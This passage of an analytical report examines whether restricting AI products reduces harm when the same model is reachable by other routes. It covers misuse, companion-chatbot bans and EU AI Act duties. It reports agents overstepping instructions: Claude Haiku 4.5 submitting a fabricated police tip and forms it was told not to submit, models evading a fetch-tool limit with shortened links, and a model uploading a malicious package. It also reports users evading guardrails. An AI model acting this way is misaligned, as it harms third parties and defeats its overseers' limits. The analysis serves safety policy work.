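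These scores don't show who causes most of the harm. They measure how concerning a case is, so someone who writes working malware but never uses it can still score highly. The sample also leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch, and the most careful attackers are probably overrepresented among them.

### When models do more of the work

The harm a low-skill person can cause depends on how much of the job the model can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

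This supports the premise about determined actors, at least for biology in 2025. If novices can't do the laboratory work even with a model's help, most of the danger comes from people who already have the skills. Restricting a chat assistant would also have prevented little harm by novices, because it was not helping them much.

However, a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. Anthropic reports that current models can assist with a range of complex research tasks and that it can no longer rule out that they would meaningfully help a sophisticated user. Even with better advice, a novice would still have to do the laboratory work by hand.

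Computer intrusion has no such physical step. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The institute had built and hardened a simulated company network, leaving no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

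The conditions favoured the models because the institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal would need a way around OpenAI's safeguards, and a real company might notice the attack. But the result shows that an attacker may need little skill once those obstacles are gone. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

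Other evidence from 2026 supports this. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reported Google's finding that criminals and state groups were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks. In one of Anthropic's cases, two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates. The group had Claude search for software flaws around the clock, and one automated process found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

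In the worked example, the 90 opportunists each caused expected harm of 1,000, and the ten highly determined actors caused 91% of the total. Suppose a better model lets each opportunist do ten times as much damage, while the highly determined actors, who were already skilled, do no more than before. The highly determined actors' share of the total then falls to 52%.

| | Harm removed before the better model | Harm removed with the better model |
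|---|---|---|
| Narrowing, with API misuse at $50 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Narrowing, with API misuse at $300 | 9% | 48% |

Deterring opportunists is now worth far more, though it still takes a higher cost on the API as well as on the product.

But a model that does more damage may also make misuse more profitable. If an opportunist now expects to gain $2,000 instead of $200, a $300 cost won't stop them, and the bottom row's 48% falls back to 0.5%. The $168 for a network intrusion is small compared with what a criminal might extort from a company. As models improve, developers have more reason to deter low-skill actors, but the same obstacle deters fewer of them.

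### Delay and detection

Making someone switch to another route can be useful even if they eventually get what they want, partly because it can delay them. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban that interrupted such an attack for a few days might give the victim time to cancel the token, but switching from Mylow to ChatGPT is far too quick to cause a useful delay.

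A refusal can also lead a company to discover a larger operation. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found the virologists' platform, which served dozens of researchers in countries where the company does not sell Claude. The operators returned within days, but by then Anthropic had shared what it knew with governments and other AI companies.

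People who move may also keep doing part of their work on the original product. The Chinese user took the Takaichi campaign elsewhere but kept using ChatGPT to edit reports, which is how OpenAI learned about the wider programme. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about an offender who had returned to its platform, and the tip led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

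Mylow's refusals would have this benefit only if someone reviewed them, and Lowe's may have no investigators who can tell a joke from a serious attempt. OpenAI can compare a ChatGPT request with the account's other requests, so a serious misuser who moves to ChatGPT could be easier to catch.

People who move elsewhere can also become harder to monitor. When Claude refused requests, the virologists' platform sent them to more permissive models, and it used services that don't retain customers' text. A Yemeni group that used Claude to write missile guidance software had built a simulation toolkit that works offline. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for state intelligence. The system runs on local models, and Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account had no effect on what was already in place.

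Whether such a move increases harm depends on how much monitoring prevented and how good the alternative is. Let *q* be the share of misuse that monitoring on the original route stops before it does damage, and *h* the harm a person can do with the alternative, as a fraction of what the original model would allow. If nobody monitors the alternative, moving there increases expected harm when

*h* > 1 − *q*

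If monitoring stops 10% of misuse, the alternative has to be more than 10% less useful for the move to reduce harm.

The value of *h* depends on the task. A model that anyone can download writes abusive comments about a politician well enough, so pushing propagandists off ChatGPT probably achieves little and means OpenAI can no longer monitor them. Designing influenza experiments requires a much more capable model. The influenza researcher also moved to weaker models on Anthropic's own servers, so Anthropic could still see the work.

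Attackers who leave monitored models can still make mistakes elsewhere. In May, Google reported that criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw and planned to use it against many targets at once. Google believed they had developed the exploit with AI, the first such case it had seen. It did not think they had used Gemini, so monitoring Gemini would not have caught them, but its researchers found the exploit and worked with the software's maker to disrupt the plan.

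## Harm that needs no determined misuser

Everyone in the worked example wanted a harmful result and was willing to go to some trouble to get it. But AI products also harm people who don't want a harmful result. A patient may get the wrong dose from a health assistant, or a teenager may grow dependent on a companion chatbot. An agent (a model that can act through tools such as a web browser) might submit a form that its user only wanted filled in. These people aren't trying to get past a restriction, so it matters much less that the same model is easy to reach another way.

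The argument against narrowing assumes that most expected harm comes from determined actors. Cases like these challenge that assumption, which makes them the basis of the best reply. Williams and colleagues make a similar argument about rival models. Their three conditions for misuse depend on what bad actors know and how easily they can switch, but accidents depend on how many people are exposed. If a second company relaxes its safeguards against harmful health advice, more people will receive such advice, even if the first company's model was already giving it.

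A rough estimate of accidental harm is

*H* = *N* × *e* × *d*

where *N* is the number of times people rely on the product for something it could get wrong, *e* the share of those occasions on which it makes a harmful mistake, and *d* the average damage from a mistake. Narrowing mainly reduces *N*. The error rate *e* depends largely on the weights, which narrowing leaves alone.

### Wrong advice taken in good faith

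Suppose Mylow answered medical questions. A customer with a sore back who came to buy a ladder might ask how many painkillers are safe to take, and follow the answer. They might never have asked a chatbot if one hadn't been open on the page.

A topic limit that does little against misuse can still work well for people who aren't trying to get around it. In Lei and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 refused far more of the plain off-topic questions than of the disguised ones. The customer with the sore back has no reason to disguise the question, so the refusal rate for plain questions better indicates how the limit would work for them.

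Some people who get no answer will ask elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 customers a year ask a pharmacy's delivery assistant about doses, and 2% of its answers, or 200, are dangerously wrong. The pharmacy then limits the assistant to deliveries. Of those customers, 6,000 ask a general chatbot with the same error rate, and 4,000 ask a pharmacist, who is dangerously wrong 0.5% of the time. The chatbot gives 120 dangerous answers and the pharmacists give 20, for a total of 140, so the limit has removed 30% of the dangerous answers even though most customers asked another AI system.

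If the general chatbot were wrong 4% of the time, the total would rise to 260, and narrowing would have made things worse. Two products with the same weights can differ this much if only one can consult the official dosage leaflets.

A topic limit also doesn't prevent mistakes within the topic. A health assistant that discusses only health can still give the wrong dose, and a finance assistant can still recommend a ruinous loan. Even a strictly limited Mylow could give a customer bad advice about wiring. To prevent such mistakes, the company would have to restrict the task further, for example by having the health assistant book appointments and pass questions about medicines to a pharmacist. Some patients would then wait longer for advice they needed, a drawback the formula leaves out.

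### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Character.AI, an app for chatting with characters that its users create, made one of the largest restrictions of this kind. It faced lawsuits and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then removed them on November 25. Teenagers can still use the app to make videos and stories, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number affected at about two million, or 10% of the app's users.

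The app could do harm without anyone trying to misuse it. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) ran nine invented personas through 25 scenarios on Character.AI and classed 35.7% of the app's responses as harmful. Harm was most common when the app supported and agreed with a persona who expressed a harmful belief or planned to do something risky. The test focused on risky conversations, so the rate across all chats is presumably much lower.

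No one appears to have counted how many of the banned teenagers moved to other apps, but some certainly looked for alternatives. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for other apps, and small developers who went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, whose platform HereHaven launched in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise on it" and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Another platform, OpenCharacter, drew its first users from Character.AI communities and now has 100,000, according to its developer.

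Even if all 100,000 had been banned teenagers, they would make up only 5% of the two million. The number who moved could be higher, because there are dozens of small platforms, as well as large uncensored ones and general chatbots. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, acknowledged that some teenagers might go to companies such as OpenAI, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

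Others may have stayed by lying about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) calls Character.AI's age limits weakly enforced and easy to avoid, though its evidence is anecdotal and may predate the new age checks that came with the ban. Some teenagers may also have stopped. KnowTechie found anger and relief on the app's Reddit forum, where one user was angry about the ban but happy that their addiction might finally end.

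The effect on total harm depends on how many people move to other platforms and which ones they choose. Many of the small platforms ask for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. The Bureau found characters built around self-harm on such platforms, including one looking for a "perfect suicide partner", and two developers said they could read users' private chats. OpenCharacter let people connect models with their safety training removed. If such platforms are three times as harmful per user as Character.AI was, a ban reduces total harm only if fewer than a third of the teenagers move to them. Total harm falls by 40% if a fifth move and rises by 50% if half do.

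### People who are already attached

Someone strongly attached to a chatbot can be as persistent as a determined misuser, without wishing anyone harm. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports interviews with people who have AI companions. At least six had moved their companion from ChatGPT to another model, such as Claude, Grok or one running on their own computer. One interviewee used "glow" instead of "love" to avoid setting off ChatGPT's guardrails. In the cost formula, these users have a high *v*, so a modest obstacle won't stop them.

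A restriction is likely to prevent more harm among people who haven't yet formed an attachment to a chatbot. A 14-year-old who opens Character.AI for the first time and can't chat has no relationship to rebuild elsewhere. This benefit would grow as more teenagers reach the age when they might have started chatting, but a study of existing users wouldn't measure it.

Losing an AI companion can itself harm existing users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 cases in which a company changed or withdrew a companion, including the Character.AI ban, and analysed the 19 that had enough data, using about seven million Reddit posts and comments. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose as soon as the changes began. Several kinds of distress rose more when a change removed something that had sustained the relationship, or when the company offered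 no practical help with the transition. Companies offered such help in only eight of the 30 cases.

The study followed each community for only two weeks after the change and used software to classify the posts, so it shows a short-term rise in distressed language but can't show whether users were better or worse off a year later. A company that restricts a companion app still has reason to phase the change in and offer help, such as a way to export old conversations or a contact for mental health support.

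The young users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) were willing to accept stronger protection for minors but objected to losing emotional and creative support along with sexual content. One stopped using a platform that asked to verify their face, because they feared being hacked or identified. A narrower restriction, such as one on sexual or romantic role-play, might give fewer people a reason to leave, but it would still allow the long conversations that some come to depend on.

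The model's provider can sometimes reduce displacement. One of the 30 changes affected Janitor AI, a companion app that lost access to another company's model because of that company's terms. A provider that enforces such terms on all its customers blocks access to the model through several products at once, though people can still switch to other providers' models.

### The false police tip

With agents, the model itself takes the harmful action. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026), Anthropic disclosed cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody had asked for. Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool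 for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

In the best-known case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the tip described seeing someone who matched the suspect's description near a street named on the page, but the page gave no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and had no intention to deceive.

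The fake murder tip from Anthropic's AI model went to spam and never reached the Philadelphia police unit that would have vetted it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay unacceptable, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times anyway because it wrongly predicted that another confirmation page would follow. The model could still submit the form, so that wrong prediction was enough to cause the error. A tool that could fill in forms but not submit them would have prevented it.

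Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. This removed the opportunity to send a false tip from those tests. Haiku is not expected to look for another route, as a criminal might, so the restriction can prevent every such incident there if it holds.

### Opportunity and tendency

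Turning off Claude's internet access did not change its weights. The same model could still invent a tip or submit the wrong form if a customer's product gave it a browser. The restriction removed an opportunity (what a deployment allows a model to do) without changing the model's tendency (how likely it is to act badly when it has the opportunity).

Anthropic is also trying to change the tendency. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is fixing or removing training tasks that reward such workarounds, and extending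 its alignment training to web search and computer use. If the training works, it will help wherever people use the new weights, but copies of the old weights will keep the tendency.

Suppose one model runs two products, each handling 100,000 forms a month. One is a form assistant that can only prepare drafts, and the other is a browser agent that can also submit them. In each product, the model tries to submit a form it shouldn't in one of every thousand tasks, or 100 times a month.

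| Situation | Wrong submissions by the form assistant | Wrong submissions by the browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0 | 100 |
| The assistant's block fails on 2% of attempts | 2 | 100 |
| The assistant gains permission to submit | 100 | 100 |
| The agent loses permission to submit | 0 | 0 |
| Training halves the error rate | 0 | 50 |

The assistant's clean record shows that its block works, but it is almost no evidence about the model. The assistant would have had the same record if the model had tried to make a wrong submission in one of every ten tasks. A company could learn more by recording blocked attempts, but a model with no submit button may make few attempts, and their number may not predict what the model would do if it had the button.

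Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 earlier showed a tendency that depended on the tools it had. In tests, it frequently took bold steps such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press, but only when testers gave it a command line, told it to take initiative and had it encounter serious wrongdoing. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) quotes Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman as saying this was not possible in normal use. An assistant without those tools would not have shown this tendency.

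Restrictions can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude a real connection. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from.

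In the link-shortening cases, Anthropic had limited the length of the web addresses its fetch tool would accept, partly to block unwanted actions, and several models got around the limit with shortened links. A tool limit can therefore become one more obstacle that a persistent model works around. Anthropic has since built automatic checks that blocked all the reported cases in testing, but this is weak evidence that they would block workarounds nobody has seen yet.

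Restricting an agent can still reduce harm when less restricted agents remain available. Suppose the browser agent in the example loses permission to submit forms, and users take 40,000 of its 100,000 monthly tasks to another agent with the same weights and full permissions. At the same error rate, wrong submissions fall from 100 to 40 a month. Restriction did far less against misusers in the earlier example because the most dangerous people were the ones who moved, whereas the tasks that move in this case are no more dangerous than the ones that stay.

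## What a safety case for a narrowed product can claim

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on a general model that the developer also sells through its own chat product and a general API. The assistant answers questions about the medicines the chain stocks and takes repeat prescription orders, and a topic filter blocks all other requests. The chain wants a safety case to show its insurer and regulator. It worries that the assistant might tell a customer to take the wrong dose, or help someone poison another person.

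"Our assistant is safe" could mean at least four things, and the filter supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does narrowing supply it? | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely gives dangerous output | Tests with ordinary and disguised questions; records of real conversations | Largely | The pharmacy |
| The assistant adds little risk to the world | A stated baseline, and what people could get elsewhere | Partly for mistakes, hardly at all for misuse | The pharmacy for mistakes, mainly the developer for misuse |
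| The underlying model will not give such output | Tests of the model without the pharmacy's limits | No | The developer, or outside testers with access |
| Narrowing makes the harm less likely overall | Total harm on every route, with and without the limits | No | No single company |

### Testing the four claims

The pharmacy can gather most of the evidence for the claim about its own assistant's output. If testers ask 3,000 representative questions and get no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, 3,000 questions would produce no dangerous answers only 5% of the time. But an assistant that answers a million questions a year could still give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 questions with no dangerous answers, so the pharmacy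 would also have to rely on records of real conversations.

Narrowing the product makes these tests more informative. Clymer and colleagues warn that a representative set of harmful requests is hard to write when there are many ways to cause harm. A pharmacy assistant offers fewer ways to cause harm than a general chatbot. The pharmacy should still report separate rates for ordinary and disguised questions.

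Very tight limits on a product's outputs can almost replace testing. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a hypothetical system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", so the model's intelligence doesn't affect what the system can do. Similarly, a pharmacy tool that could answer only "in stock" or "out of stock" could never recommend a dose, though it might be wrong about the stock.

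The claim that the assistant adds little risk needs a baseline. For poisoning, the pharmacy could use the developer's chat product, but an unfiltered assistant would also seem to add little risk by that comparison. For wrong doses, the baseline is what customers would otherwise have done, such as reading the leaflet or asking a pharmacist, and the pharmacy can study that itself.

The filter provides no evidence about the underlying model, because it removes opportunities for bad answers without changing the model's tendency to give them. If it blocks a question before the model receives it, nobody learns how the model would have replied. The pharmacy could send the same questions through the general API, but this would test the model and the developer's safeguards together, and only for the current version. The developer can test the model with the safeguards off.

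The pharmacy would therefore depend on what the developer tells it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from AI and other high-risk industries. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. The scores measure the documents rather than the companies' conduct, and some companies have since rewritten their frameworks. The frameworks also deal with catastrophes, so even one with a perfect score might not mention wrong doses.

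To show that narrowing reduces harm overall, the pharmacy could switch the filter on in a randomly chosen half of its regions and compare the number of serious dosing accidents. If each half would have 20 accidents a year without the filter, and the filter prevents a quarter of them, the expected yearly counts are 20 and 15, but chance typically moves the difference by about six. The trial would need to run for more than five years before the expected difference reached twice the typical chance variation. Deliberate poisonings are far rarer, so no such trial could detect a change in them, and the pharmacy would have to estimate the effect from how difficult the other routes are.

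An honest safety case would report the product's measured rate of dangerous output and claim that the product adds only a small risk over a named baseline. It would attribute any claims about the model to its developer, and present the overall effect of narrowing the product as an estimate.

### From safeguard tests to expected harm

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how much evidence a claim about misuse requires. Their hypothetical developer argues that an AI assistant doesn't raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. To support this, the developer argues that the assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices along one known path to harm, that the safeguards and the developer's policies keep that risk below the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

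To gather the evidence, experts first write a set of requests that a novice on this path would make. The developer then pays a red team to try to get past its safeguards and obtain the answers. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The developer also records how long each member of the red team takes.

Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer instead tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team sets the added time by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

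The result is *E*(*r*), the extra time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. A novice who would make *Q* requests a day without safeguards then needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, instead of *r*/*Q*, to reach the same chance of success:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Here *p*_pre is the chance of success without safeguards and *p*_post the chance with them. The developer uses *p*_post to estimate the expected annual harm, *R*, and the risk attributable to the assistant is

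*U* = *R*(assistant with safeguards) − *R*(no assistant)

When people can reach the same weights by a second route, the last term is the first to change. In the pharmacy's case, people with "no assistant" can still use the model through the general API. Suppose the expected harm from novice poisoners is as follows (the numbers are invented).

| AI that novices can use | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|
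| None | 10 |
| The pharmacy assistant only | 11 |
| The general API only | 14 |
| Both | 14 |

The pharmacy could report an added risk of 1 by testing its assistant as if nothing else existed, or 0 by counting the API in the baseline. Each figure is correct for its baseline, but neither includes the risk of 4 that the weights add. Only a safety case for the model, written by the developer, would include it.

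The other route also affects *E*(*r*). Clymer and colleagues let the red team use anything a novice could, including other AI models, but the graders accept only text that came from the assistant under test. A tester would get no credit for an answer from the general API, though the answer would help a real poisoner just as much. To measure the risk from the weights, the graders would have to accept answers from every route.

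The pharmacy would have the most trouble showing that the safeguards will stay in place. The hypothetical developer argues that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove them. But the developer is an outsider to the pharmacy, and it can replace the model or loosen its refusals for commercial reasons. The example also relies on a promise to correct any dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary. The pharmacy could switch off its assistant in a day, but the poisoner could still use the API.

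### Does safety belong to the model or the system?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024, in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether it makes sense to call a model safe at all. Their first example is a phishing email, which looks like any other email. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The pharmacy has the same difficulty when someone asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, since a worried parent and a poisoner could use identical words.

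The pharmacy knows more about its customers than the developer does, which may give its narrowed product an advantage. It can check, for instance, whether the person asking has a prescription for the medicine. But Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that an adversary can withhold the context that would reveal their purpose, and the poisoner can do this by taking the question to the general API.

They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be placed where attackers use the output, as email scanners are for phishing. The pharmacy's equivalent would be a limit on how much of a dangerous medicine one person can buy. Such a limit works whichever AI system the buyer consulted, or if they consulted none.

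In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think it is important to train models to refuse to generate child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also leave overreliance on flawed medical advice outside their argument, and accept that studying models makes sense for that risk. Their objection therefore applies much more to the pharmacy's claims about poisoners than to its claims about wrong doses.

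The case for assessing models first rests on the "inability safety case" described in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in which a developer tests whether a model has the skills that a harm requires. If the model lacks them, it can't usefully help anyone cause that harm, whether they are a customer, a reseller's client or a thief. One set of tests then covers every route to the model, at least until someone trains the missing skills into a copy. The developer can also run the tests before any product exists, while it can still improve the security around the weights or decide not to sell the model.

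An inability case, which argues that a model cannot help with the harm, gets harder to make as models improve. Clymer and colleagues start from a model that can already help, which rules out that case. The developer must then show that its safeguards work. Safeguards can differ between ways of accessing the model, so a good result for the chat product may not apply to a fine-tuning service.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The problem of multiple routes supports this position, because evidence about what a model can't do applies on every route, but only the pharmacy's own system can take a customer's prescriptions into account.

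In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found no standard way for companies to list what a product depends on or who is responsible where one company's component meets another's. They warn that the lack of a standard creates blind spots and weakens accountability further down the supply chain. In the pharmacy's case, each company could reasonably assume that the other had tested the model's advice on overdoses.

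### How EU law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to companies that provide general-purpose models and companies that build systems on them. Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires model providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

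Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These duties apply to the model itself, so they come closest to covering every route. But Gipiškis and colleagues summarise systemic risk as a threat to things like public health or safety whose harms can spread rapidly, so a single poisoning would probably not count.

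Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for model providers. It can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A pharmacy that can't get the required documentation from its developer can complain to the Commission.

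The pharmacy would be the provider of its own assistant. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuning the model would not make the pharmacy a provider of the model unless the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

Its heaviest duties would depend on whether the assistant's intended purpose makes it "high-risk". Taking orders probably wouldn't make it high-risk, but recommending doses might, especially if the assistant counted as a medical device. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's guidelines on this classification were still in draft in July. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*.

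Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, describe known ways the system fails, and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A high-risk provider must also have a written agreement with its model supplier covering the information and technical access it needs. A pharmacy could use that agreement to obtain evidence about the model, but Article 25 gives it no control over the developer's other customers.

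Two products with the same weights can have different supervisors. Under Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also made the model, such as a developer's own chat product. A national authority would normally supervise the pharmacy's assistant. If that authority were investigating a high-risk system and couldn't get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to supply it.

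A newer rule, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The regulation's explanation of the ban ties it to each system's own safeguards and doesn't mention whether people could get the same images elsewhere. A company that restricted one of its image tools and left another open would therefore still have to justify the open tool's safeguards.

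### Measures that cover several routes

The pharmacy can ask its developer for many safeguards, and a large chain may get them. But most of those it can obtain concern its own traffic, and it has little control over the measures that would stop a poisoner from switching to another route to the same model.

| Measure | What the pharmacy can do or require | What only others can provide | Cost to legitimate users |
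|---|---|---|---|
| Common safeguards | Require notice before safeguards on its own traffic change | The developer sets them on its own services, and on cloud platforms by contract | Refusals of harmless questions everywhere |
| Vetting customers | Check its own customers, for example by prescription number | The developer and cloud companies check API customers | Lost privacy, and exclusion of people without documents |
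| Duties on resellers | Stop others from reselling its assistant, with logins and usage limits | The developer writes them into contracts; lawmakers can make them binding | Less confidentiality and higher prices |
| Shared information on bans | Report suspicious users, and pass on a code that identifies each one | Developers and cloud companies compare records | A wrongful ban may follow someone everywhere |

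Applying the same safeguards to the assistant and the API could close the gap between them, but those safeguards can block too much. If the developer blocked every question about dangerous doses, nurses and carers would lose useful answers, and the assistant could no longer warn customers about overdoses. The developer might then exempt the pharmacy from the block. That would leave the assistant less guarded than the API, as Claude Security was for some customers, and the topic filter would start to matter for preventing misuse.

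A developer could instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the weights, so that even a stolen copy would lack it. Clymer and colleagues describe doing this by leaving harmful material out of the training data or by "unlearning", which erases knowledge after training. They note that current unlearning methods are fragile and that dangerous knowledge often has legitimate uses. A model that knew less about poisons, for example, would presumably be worse at recognising an accidental poisoning.

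The number of legitimate customers that vetting excludes depends mostly on how many people are vetted. Suppose a developer has a million customers, of whom 100 are misusers, and an identity check stops 90 of the misusers but also turns away 1% of everyone else. The check would exclude about 10,000 legitimate customers, or 111 for every misuser stopped. If the developer checked only the 20,000 customers who wanted its most dangerous capabilities, and all 100 misusers were among them, the check would still stop 90 misusers but exclude only about 200 legitimate customers. That is a strong reason to leave ordinary use open and vet only the customers who want specific capabilities.

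Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would cover authorised cloud platforms, where monitoring now varies. It would do less about grey-market resellers, which already break the developer's rules and may operate in another country. Closer monitoring could also reduce the privacy of the pharmacy's customers, because a cloud company might store and review questions about their health.

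When providers share information about bans, misusers take longer to switch between them. Suppose a misuser needs five days to build each new false identity and expects six bans. On one platform, the bans would add 30 days. If three other platforms offered the same weights and didn't share ban records, the misuser could use each identity on all four platforms before building another, and most of the delay would disappear. Developers of different models can also share information, as OpenAI did when it warned Anthropic about an offender.

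A shared list also spreads mistakes. If three companies each wrongly ban one legitimate customer in 10,000, and their mistakes are independent, almost nobody loses access to all three. If each company automatically copied the others' bans, about three in 10,000 would lose access to all three. The companies could reduce that number by treating another company's ban as a reason to review an account before closing it, though a misuser could keep using the account during the review.
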